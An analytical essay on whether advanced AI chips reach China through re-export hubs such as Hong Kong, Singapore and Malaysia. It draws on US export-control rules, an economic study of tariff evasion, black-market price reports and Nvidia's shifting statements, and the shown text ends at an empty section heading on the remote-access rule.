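# Re-export hubs and free zones as a guide to how AI chips evade export controls

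## How re-export hubs work and what the chip controls forbid

A re-export hub is a port or country that imports goods in bulk and distributes them across a region. Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai are the usual examples. Wholesalers there import phones, machine parts, clothing and computers, hold them for days or months, and send them on largely unchanged to buyers in other countries. This last step is called re-export.

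Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. US prosecutors have since charged people with smuggling such chips to China. Smuggling of this kind is a form of diversion, which means moving goods to a buyer, place or use other than the authorised one. People disagree about how much the ordinary business of hubs can teach about chip diversion. Some expect chips to follow the routes that other restricted goods took. Others answer that wholesale trade is a poor model for AI servers, which are scarce and expensive machines that few firms make and few can run. Some also object to the comparison itself, because most hub trade is lawful and nobody should presume it suspect. Judging between these views requires knowing what hubs are for and exactly what US law forbids.

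### What a hub is for

The simplest reason to ship through a re-export hub is freight. An exporter with small orders for six countries can send them all to the hub in one bulk load, and a freight forwarder there combines them with other firms' goods bound for the same places. Combining goods into one shipment or one warehouse stock is called consolidation. A distributor with a warehouse in Singapore can also fill an order from Jakarta in days, while a factory might need weeks. Many hubs also have free zones, where traders can store goods and send them on without formally bringing them into the host country's customs territory. A trader owes no import duty on goods that stay in the zone until they leave the country.

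The other reason is knowledge of who sells what, and how well they make it. Hong Kong provides good evidence of this. In *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade*, Feenstra and Hanson (2002) found that 53% of China's exports between 1988 and 1998 went through Hong Kong as re-exports, at an average mark-up of 24%. That figure is net of customs, insurance and freight charges, so shipping costs cannot explain it. Mark-ups were highest on differentiated products (a particular toy or jacket, as opposed to a standard commodity), products whose export prices varied a lot, and products going to countries that traded little with China. In these cases foreign buyers have the most trouble telling good suppliers from bad ones, and gain the most from a middleman who can. Li & Fung, a Hong Kong trading house with no factories of its own, earned commissions of 7–12% for finding producers, checking quality and,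 on larger orders, managing production across some 7,500 independent plants.

Only part of the 24% mark-up paid for services. Mark-ups were also higher on goods going to countries with high corporate taxes, which suggests that some firms used their prices to move profits to Hong Kong.

Feenstra and Hanson mention another motive that bears directly on diversion. Goods could often travel straight from the Chinese factory to the foreign buyer while the Hong Kong trader handled only the deal. One reason to bring them through Hong Kong is to keep the supplier and the buyer from learning each other's names and cutting out the middleman. Honest traders therefore want, and pay for, a route that hides the supplier and the buyer from each other.

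The share of world trade that works like this is uncertain. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2007) cites a 2004 study's estimate of around 17%, which is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It also reports that about 23% of US exports to mainland China went through Hong Kong. Such shares can change quickly. In the paper's data, the share of the rest of the world's exports to China that passed through Hong Kong fell from 26% in 1996 to 20% in 2001.

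### One consignment and its papers

People use "transit", "transshipment" and "re-export" loosely, but the differences affect what officials can see. Goods in transit cross a country without clearing its customs, and Hong Kong leaves them out of its re-export figures. Transshipped goods travel to their destination through a third country, where they change carrier or paperwork. In a re-export, a firm in the hub receives the goods before someone sends them on. If a crate only changes planes in Singapore on its way to a known customer in Jakarta, US law treats the shipment as an export to Indonesia. If a Singapore firm buys the crate and later sells it to a customer in Jakarta, US law treats this as an export to Singapore followed by a re-export to Indonesia, and for a controlled item each step may need its own US licence.

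To see what happens to the record, suppose a server maker in California makes an ordinary sale of forty office servers, with no controlled chips in them, to a distributor in Singapore that wants them for stock. The purchase order and commercial invoice list the distributor as the buyer, and the airline's waybill lists it as the consignee. Before the goods leave, the exporter or its forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the US government and receives a transaction number as proof. The filing gives Singapore as the destination because that is the only destination the exporter knows. When the servers arrive, warehouse staff write a receiving report, log the machines in inventory and shelve them beside stock from other makers.

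Six weeks later a reseller in Jakarta orders twelve of the servers for a hospital. The distributor writes a new invoice, a carrier issues a new waybill, and Singapore's customs service receives an export declaration. The hospital may appear only on the reseller's own invoice.

The final destination was already missing from the first invoice and the US export filing, though nobody lied, because the hospital had not yet ordered the servers when they left California. Only the distributor's inventory log links the two sets of papers, if it includes serial numbers, and that log is a private record in another country. Published statistics do not fill the gap because, as Fisman and colleagues note, data on re-exports generally leave out the intermediate country. The end user, meaning the party that finally uses the goods as distinct from the buyer or consignee on the papers, is missing because the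 servers were sold into stock. Had the server maker sold the twelve machines directly to the hospital, every document could have named the hospital, even with the same stop in Singapore.

AI servers come with more paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list what an auditor would want to compare: the licence or the exception that replaces it, the export classification number, the export filing, the invoice, the purchase order, a statement of end use and end user, carrier tracking data, waybills and warehouse records. The statement names an end user, which the paperwork for the office servers did not, but it is only a declaration. Avellar and Grunewald warn that people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They rate document checks on their own as useful against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

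### From chip designer to end user

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. A company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip and owns the product. Contract factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, make it. A server maker such as Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE then builds the chips into servers, typically eight to a server.

Some customers, usually very large ones such as the big cloud companies, buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server maker, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. A distributor is a large wholesaler that stocks and ships products for many makers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major ones, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors seldom sell to end users. They sell to the many resellers around the world, which are usually smaller local firms.

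A cloud company that orders directly and takes delivery at its own data centre leaves a record much like that of the hospital buying straight from the factory. But a server that goes from maker to distributor to reseller passes through the same kind of gap as the twelve machines for Jakarta. By the time it reaches the reseller, Nvidia, the seller with the most at stake, is three sales away.

### What US law controls

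The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its chip rules date from October 2022, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) built on them a year later. The rules cover chips above certain performance thresholds and the servers that contain them.

US export controls apply to an item no matter who owns it; in the government's words, "the law follows the goods." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. A reseller in Dubai who has never dealt with an American company still needs a US licence to send a controlled server to Shanghai, and can face US penalties for shipping it without one. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS regulates them through the foreign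 direct product rule, which applies US law to a foreign-made item if US technology or software went into making it or the plant that made it.

Whether a sale needs a licence then depends mainly on two tests. The destination test is whether the chip is going to a listed country. China has been on the list from the start, and the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. The list has since grown, most recently on 19 November 2026, when a new rule added Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

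Under the headquarters test, sellers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply these chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test applies wherever the buyer is located, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Beijing firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

For about a year, exporters had some doubt about whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved it into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied, because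 it was older than the scheme. The same guidance let bona fide data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

The two tests need different evidence. A seller can apply the destination test with an accurate waybill, which lists the delivery address. Shipping papers don't show a buyer's ultimate parent, so the seller has to look for it in company registers and ownership records as part of its customer checks. A hub can defeat either test. Stock resold from a warehouse can end up in another country without the first seller's knowledge, and a locally registered company can take delivery at the address on the invoice and still belong to a parent in Shenzhen.

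Until the November 2026 rule, renting out computing power fell outside both tests as long as the owner of the chips was not a restricted buyer. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

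### Which chips China can lawfully buy

Total processing performance (TPP) also determines which chips now have a lawful route to China. It is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set limits of 21,000 on total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. BIS now reviews applications to export chips under both limits to China or Macau case by case, where before it presumed it would refuse them. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

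| Proposed sale | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip, exported from the United States to an end user in China or Macau | Case by case, if the applicant meets the conditions |
| H200-class chip, re-exported to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class chip, to a company outside China with a Chinese parent | Presumption of denial |
| Faster chip, to China by any route | Presumption of denial |

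Under the licence conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own users. Because only exports from the United States qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States first, where it is subject to a 25% tariff. The lawful route to China is designed to avoid third-country hubs, so an H200 that reaches a Chinese buyer from a distributor's stock in Singapore has almost certainly come without a licence.

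Deliveries under this policy have been late and small compared with what Washington approved. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but by mid-May 2026 none had been sold to them because the Chinese government would not let them buy, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Brookings attributes this to Beijing's wish to build up its own chip industry and its distrust of a supplier whose government had already reversed itself on an earlier chip, the H20. In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips that each had US permission to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia disclosed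 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Many of the chips seem to have got no further than a hub. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands. Nvidia may not have booked most of the revenue yet, much of the stock may have come from outside its licensed sales, or the estimate may be too high.

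Lawful supply competes with diversion, because a company that can buy an H200 with a licence has little reason to pay the premium a smuggler charges over the ordinary price. As of late November 2026 that competition looks weak. Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, companies outside the approved ten never had access to them, and nobody in China can lawfully import a Blackwell chip. Beijing's import curbs might also keep out diverted H200s, though it is unclear how strictly Chinese customs officers apply them to chips that arrive without US papers.

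## The case that chips will follow the old re-export routes

A Chinese company that cannot get a licensed H200, or wants something faster, needs someone abroad to buy the chips and pass them on. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, lists transshipment through Southeast Asia as one way restricted Nvidia chips reach Hong Kong and mainland China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a lucrative and apparently growing trade through third countries, and cites the middlemen who helped spyware spread as a precedent.

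Few officials watch these routes, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think-tank. In Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, an article from *The Economist*, Grunewald noted that in 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* proposes remedies including licences for chip exports to key third countries and end-user checks in South-East Asia. Both measures make most sense if those places are where chips are diverted from legal trade.

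The argument is that a hub already has the warehouses, freight forwarders and small trading firms that diversion needs, and its ordinary paperwork often leaves out the end user. By this reasoning, once a restricted buyer (one that may not receive the chips without a licence) offers enough above the ordinary price, somebody in the hub will take the order. A Chinese distributor made a similar point to the *Financial Times*, in a remark that Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* repeats: "given the huge profit, arbitrators will always find a way."

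The best evidence of how much of a hub's normal-looking trade is used to break rules comes from a study of Chinese tariffs. Stories about individual smugglers cannot show that share, and a distributor's confidence is poor evidence.

### Tariffs and the Hong Kong detour

Between 1996 and 2001, China charged the same tariff on a foreign product whether it came directly from the exporting country or through Hong Kong, a separate customs territory. An importer who meant to pay the tariff saved no tax by going through Hong Kong. But if some traders used Hong Kong middlemen because the middlemen knew how to get goods into China without paying, products with higher tariffs should have been shipped through Hong Kong more often.

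Fisman and colleagues tested this on roughly 4,600 product categories a year. They took direct exports to China from the records of 29 exporting countries, and exports through Hong Kong from Hong Kong's statistics. For each product, they divided exports through Hong Kong by all exports to China to get the indirect share, then compared that share with the tariff.

Among products in the same industry and year, each extra percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.29-point higher share of trade going through Hong Kong. At the average tariff of 19%, that comes to about 5.5 points. The average share going through Hong Kong was 23%, so evasion may explain almost a quarter of that trade.

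The figure of almost a quarter comes from one of the paper's larger estimates. When Fisman and colleagues followed each product over time to control for lasting differences between products, the effect fell to 0.11. It was 0.17 when they used only the change from 1996 to 2001. By the same arithmetic, these estimates imply that evasion was about 9% and 14% of indirect trade. All three estimates are statistically significant, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

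The study did not observe evasion directly, so the argument depends on ruling out innocent explanations. There is evidence against one of these, that Hong Kong middlemen were good at obtaining lawful tariff exemptions, which are worth more when tariffs are high. If that were the cause, the pattern should be strongest among products for which China granted many exemptions. Instead, it was strong (0.44) among products with the fewest exemptions and disappeared among those that entered almost entirely duty-free.

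The pattern does not seem to arise because high-tariff goods happened to be the ones that need an expert middleman. Feenstra and Hanson found that need for differentiated products, but the pattern also held for standard commodities, at 0.17 against 0.28 for differentiated goods, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two. Freight savings do not seem to be the reason either. When Fisman and colleagues added each product's share of total trade as a rough measure of shipment size, the 0.29 estimate did not change.

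Two further details of the study matter for chips. The effect weakened as tariffs rose, and the economist Martin Feldstein suggested that at very high rates more traders turn to outright smuggling, which no customs office records. The study also relies on Hong Kong's statistics being accurate, and its explanation requires that some goods could cross the Chinese border without paying the tariff, so a hub can keep accurate records and still be used for fraud. It cites a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report that "unofficial channels" would bring a container of fresh fruit from Hong Kong into the Pearl River Delta for $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route cost.

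### The trader's sums

Fisman and colleagues set out a simple model of the choice each trader faces. Let V be the value of the goods and τ the tariff rate, so that evading the tariff saves τV. Evasion has a fixed cost C, whatever the size of the consignment. It also has a cost that grows with the saving, γτV, where γ is a fraction below one; a middleman's cut would be an example. Finally there is a random cost η, which differs from trader to trader. One has a cousin in the customs house and another has nobody. The trader evades if the saving is larger than the costs:

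τV > C + γτV + η

Moving the first two costs to the left gives the condition for rerouting:

(1 − γ)τV − C > η

If F(x) is the fraction of traders whose random cost is no higher than x, the share of trade that goes through the hub to evade the tariff is F((1 − γ)τV − C). A higher tariff raises the number in brackets, so more traders find the detour worthwhile. If random costs are spread evenly over some range, the share rises linearly with the tariff, and the 0.29 is an estimate of the slope.

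For chips, the price premium p replaces the tariff. It is how much more a restricted buyer pays than an authorised one, as a share of the ordinary price. A trader who diverts servers worth V gains pV. C now covers the company, the contacts and the paperwork, and γ is the part of the premium that goes to others along the way.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.3, the premium is 40%, the fixed cost is $500,000 and a server ordinarily sells for $300,000.

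| Servers diverted | Premium left after γ | After the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.4 × $300,000 = $84,000 | −$416,000 |
| 10 | 0.7 × 0.4 × $3,000,000 = $840,000 | +$340,000 |

An order of one server is unprofitable. The break-even point is six, and an order of ten is profitable for any trader whose random cost is below $340,000. A trader who already has the company and the contacts from an earlier deal or another business has a lower C and can profit from a smaller order. This is the economic reason to expect chips to follow the old re-export routes.

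### What restricted buyers pay

A premium of 40% was realistic until about the start of 2026. An industry executive quoted by Beven put the premium on banned chips at 30–50% in the first half of 2025. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported a 50% premium on racks of eight B200s. Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* reported that resellers were asking the same premium for servers with eight H200s in January 2026.

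Then the price of Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight of a newer Blackwell chip, rose sharply. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* relays what traders told the *Financial Times* in mid-2026. *倒卖B300*, from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives quotes collected in Shenzhen up to October and a factory price of about $550,000. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a figure for November. The latest figure, a reported $3 million, is in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang 方, 2026), a Taiwanese account of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*.

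| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Ordinary price | Premium | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | 4m yuan (about $0.55m) | $400,000 | about 40% | OODA Loop |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | $400,000 | about 175% | OODA Loop |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17m yuan (about $2.5m) | $550,000 | about 360% | Caijing |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8m | $550,000 | about 410% | Downing |
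| 3 December 2026 | $3m | $550,000 | about 445% | Fang |

The percentages are calculated from the prices, using Caijing's factory price for the last three rows. They probably overstate the premium most buyers pay, because these are mostly asking prices for immediate delivery, and Shenzhen resellers told the *South China Morning Post* that they had no B300s left to deliver. In September, Caijing saw a contract for a B300 at 10.3 million yuan including tax, a premium of about 180%, with delivery in four to eight weeks. A B300 for immediate delivery cost over 15 million yuan that month. One middleman said that the servers on sale for immediate delivery came from broken contracts. If a seller has promised a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reaches 13 million, the seller can pay the buyer a 30% penalty and still make almost 4 million more by selling to someone else.

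Even so, at the December quote a single B300 server sells for $2.45 million above the ordinary price. With the same illustrative γ and fixed cost, the trader keeps about $1.2 million of that, so one server is now enough to make the trade profitable.

As the model predicts, newcomers have entered the trade. Caijing found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to broker B300s in Shenzhen. One evening, forty or fifty people gathered at a hotel where a server owner was said to be staying, but the broker who asked around found only other middlemen. Most middlemen earn nothing, and the large profits go to transit companies outside mainland China that can get the machines. Sellers still find middlemen useful because each one puts another person between the seller and a possible informer.

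The tariff study can't be used to estimate how much diversion a premium of this size should cause, since multiplying 0.29 by 445 gives an impossible indirect share of 129%. Only the direction of the effect carries over, and even that needs care. Beijing set its tariffs and traders took them as given, whereas the premium is set in the market that smugglers supply. It rises when buyers want more chips, which should increase diversion. But it also rises when policing makes chips harder to deliver, and then a high premium is a sign of less diversion.

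In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and buyers looked for substitutes. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China unlawfully over the next three months. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling rose from 2024 to 2025, and attributes part of the rise to the stronger incentive that tighter controls created. The jump in black-market prices in 2026 looks more like a result of short supply. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* links it to US enforcement and to a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, tripled in price over the same months, which is consistent with buyers taking whatever they could find.

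### Prison, and whose law forbids the sale

The most serious objection to the comparison is that risking prison is very different from dodging a tariff. Fisman and colleagues assume that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. But the Export Control Reform Act allows up to twenty years in prison for a wilful violation, and few people treat that risk like an ordinary financial loss.

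Tariff smugglers in China also risked severe punishment, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. In November 2000, within the years the study covers, Chinese courts sentenced fourteen people to death over a smuggling ring in the port of Xiamen, yet the pattern still appears in the data.

The model can also include punishment. Let q be the chance of conviction and L the financial loss that the trader would consider as bad as being convicted. The condition becomes (1 − γ)pV − C − qL > η. The example of ten servers at a 40% premium left $340,000, so with a 5% chance of conviction, the trader goes ahead only if L is below $6.8 million. Many people would value their liberty at more than that, so the objection is a strong one at 2025 premiums. Ten B300s at the December quote would leave about $16.7 million, and the same trader would go ahead unless L exceeded $333 million.

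Some people won't smuggle chips at any price, and an established distributor that did could lose its supply from Nvidia and its whole business. The threat of prison therefore leaves the trade to people who have little to lose or who never expect to be tried in an American court.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that Chinese rules allowed their import if the importer cleared customs and paid the taxes. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a field investigation by the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus, concluded that from inside China the trade is "just a market."

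The legal risk in diverting chips falls at a different point than it did in evading tariffs. Tariff evaders broke Chinese law at the Chinese border and had to get their goods past customs there. An importer of diverted chips could declare them truthfully, because the offence had already taken place abroad, when somebody sent them towards China without a US licence. One deal that Caijing followed, for restricted AMD servers in a Hong Kong warehouse, stalled over how much of China's 13% value-added tax the seller would bear. Only the people who handle the chips before they reach China have to fear punishment for the export, and they can charge for that risk.

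Second, sellers can look for customers openly. This lowers the cost of finding a buyer, which is a large part of C in most illegal trades. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen, with a range of 57% to 96%.

An open market at the destination therefore makes chips easier to divert than the tariff comparison alone would suggest, but Beijing has been closing that market. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* said in early 2026 that China had not prohibited sales of these chips "until recently", and customs then began holding up even licensed H200s. Caijing warns that people who arrange deals in smuggled servers may be accomplices to smuggling under Chinese law, and that courts may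 not enforce their contracts. These restrictions are making the chip trade more like the tariff trade, because somebody again has to get the goods past Chinese customs.

### Five predictions

If chips do follow the old routes, the known cases and the trade records should show the following.

1. Diverted chips pass mainly through places that already redistribute electronics, such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, because the fixed cost of a new scheme is lowest there. Routes through countries with little re-export trade would count against this. C4ADS reports diversion through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia, so the prediction is not a safe one.

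2. Diversion rises with the premium, if risk stays the same. Because policing also raises prices, comparing one month's price with another's is a poor test. It is better to compare different chips at the same moment, or the weeks before and after a rule that suddenly increases demand. The prediction fails if smugglers mostly carry chips on which they earn little extra.

3. Small intermediaries and newly founded firms do most of the carrying. They have no reputation to protect, and their owners can abandon them. Their consignments need not be small, since a fixed cost rewards large orders. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* offers some support from the buying end: regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the purchases it found by Chinese universities and research institutes. If large, long-established companies turn out to have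 moved most of the chips, the old hub trade is the wrong model.

4. The chips travel among lawful goods and under ordinary descriptions. A source told *The Economist* that smugglers mislabel restricted products to get them past customs, and C4ADS found restricted chips inside large orders for many products, though these were purchase contracts within China and not shipping papers. The alternative is that the papers describe the servers correctly and lie only about who will use them. Inspectors who open crates would catch the first kind of fraud and miss the second.

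5. When officials police one hub, the trade moves to another. In the model, enforcement in Singapore raises C in Singapore and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Prices already give some reason for doubt, since a B300 would hardly have reached $3 million if rerouting were quick and cheap. A new test began in November 2026, when the US rule on remote access took effect. Sellers have since offered thousands of B300s that were meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. If the prediction is right, some of those machines will turn up in China by way of countries that have not yet attracted much attention.

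## The case that AI servers are not ordinary wholesale goods

All five predictions treat an AI server as a product like any other, which a trader can buy in a hub and send on. There are two reasons to doubt that. One is that AI servers are too few, too large and too easy to trace to pass through wholesale channels unnoticed as phones do, which is roughly what Nvidia has argued in public. The other is that a Chinese AI company wants computing power, and can get it from a chip in another country without owning the chip. The second reason would hold even if Nvidia were wrong about tracing, so the two need separate answers.

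### A heavy machine with a serial number

Anyone who wants to divert phones can buy them from thousands of wholesalers, but most restricted AI chips come from Nvidia, and a few server makers build most of the machines that hold them. The paper trail of a diverted server therefore usually starts with one of a few firms. The servers also carry serial numbers, so if investigators find a server in Shenzhen, they should be able to identify the company that built it and the customer that first bought it.

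The machines are also difficult to house and run. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and can draw 10 kilowatts, and the largest Blackwell systems fill a whole rack and need liquid cooling. The buyer needs a building with enough power, engineers who can link the servers together, and technical support when a chip fails. A seller with a large order therefore has good reason to visit the site, and would notice if it were an empty warehouse. Demand for the best chips also exceeds supply, so Nvidia loses little by turning away a doubtful customer.

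In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He cited the size of the machines, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in anyone's backpack. When the *Financial Times* reported two months later that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China unlawfully, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because, it said, it provides service and support only for authorised products.

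### How Nvidia's position changed

Huang has since dropped the claim that there is no evidence of diversion. He had reportedly also made that claim to Congress in March 2025, the month Singapore arrested several people for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China. On 1 December 2026, members of the House of Representatives questioned him behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours. Afterwards, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026).

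Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. In his prepared remarks, Huang told the House that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he wanted to find out whether recent reports that it had were true. Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026) reported that he also said Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting".

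In under two years, Nvidia went from saying there was no evidence of diversion to saying it had not knowingly sold to a diverter. The newer claim is easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that servers can be traced. If Nvidia can trace its servers, it should know where Megaspeed's went, and if it can't, it matters little that they are traceable in principle. Megaspeed was also the kind of customer that a site visit should catch. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Deutscher relays reporting that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips even after adding it to an internal "block list".

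Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. As of 1 December no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). But the sales after the block-listing weaken Nvidia's argument even if no chips were diverted, because they suggest that Nvidia was warned and kept selling.

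Nvidia has also changed how it checks its sales. In May 2026 it told shareholders that it had no chief compliance officer, as Estrada notes in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (2026). By December it had created that post and one for a vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and deployed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggling. These changes suggest that Nvidia did not fully know where its chips were.

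### Small orders and resellers

Most diverted chips probably never pass through a deal that Nvidia sees, since Epoch AI estimates that the large majority go through middlemen. A serial number helps only someone who can match it to a record, and each firm in the sales chain keeps its own records. To follow one server from the factory to Shenzhen, an investigator needs records from firms in several countries, and the last reseller may have kept none or falsified them. The serial number is more useful once somebody has found the server, but the people running a smuggled server have no reason to report it. The criminal case against people linked to Super Micro suggests that server makers cannot always be counted on to prevent smuggling either.

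Size is less of an obstacle than the two-ton figure suggests, because that figure is for a full rack and an eight-chip server fits on a pallet. Running smuggled chips without official support costs more but is still possible. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired restricted Nvidia chips.

Site visits also give people who divert chips a reason to place small orders. A visit costs a seller about the same whether the customer wants one server or a thousand, so sellers have reason to save visits for large orders. In 2025 the fixed cost of setting up a scheme favoured larger orders, but at December 2026 prices diverting a single server can cover that cost, so the orders least likely to get a visit have become profitable.

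Nvidia's argument holds for the largest users. A company that trains leading models needs many thousands of matching chips in one place, with the network equipment to connect them, and buying these a few at a time from brokers would be slow and very expensive. Until recently, a customer of that size had a simpler, lawful option.

### Computing power without the chip

Cigarettes have to reach the smoker and spare parts have to reach the factory, but a company that trains an AI model needs the result of a long calculation, and the country where the chips are located makes little difference to that result.

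Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train a model and can't buy the chips. It signs a contract with a data centre operator in Malaysia, which buys and owns the servers. The company's engineers log in from Hangzhou, copy their data and program onto the servers, and train the model for some weeks. Then they download the finished model, which is a file of numbers. A model with 700 billion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes and fits on one hard drive. No chip has gone to China, and the invoice and waybill for the servers correctly gave Malaysia as the place of use.

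When training data is too bulky to send over a network, people carry it. *The Wall Street Journal* described a case in 2025 in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, loaded the contents onto rented Nvidia servers, and planned to take the trained model home. Unlike restricted goods in wholesale trade, the servers did not have to be shipped to the buyer.

A Chinese company can also have a subsidiary abroad buy and install the chips. Unlike renting, this already required a licence under the headquarters test, though some sellers seem to have thought otherwise during the year of uncertainty until the May 2026 guidance settled the question. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a source in the chip supply chain said hundreds of thousands of chips had moved this way.

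That estimate comes from one anonymous person. Even 200,000 chips would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers, and a number that large is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the licence requirement by letter. If so, the chips reached the subsidiaries through server makers and distributors, had licences, or were fewer than the source thought.

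How much computing power Chinese companies rent is even less certain. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) carries a Reuters report that they train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, but gives no quantity. The thousands of B300s that came up for resale in November, after a new US rule restricted such rentals, suggest that the amount was large.

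However, black-market prices show that renting was never a full substitute for buying. In October 2026, when renting was still lawful, a B300 server in Shenzhen cost about 360% more than its factory price. Nobody would pay that if they could easily rent the same machine in Malaysia. Foreign data centres may have been full, and some buyers may be unable to send their data abroad or unwilling to depend on a service that Washington could cut off, as it has since tried to do.

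Lawful renting also made diversion harder to recognise. A little-known data centre company in South-East Asia with mostly Chinese customers might order ten thousand chips for a legal business or to ship to China, and the two orders would look the same to the seller. Estrada points out that this is the central question about Megaspeed, because serving Chinese customers from outside China could be lawful, but sending them the physical chips without a licence was not.

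### The rule on remote access

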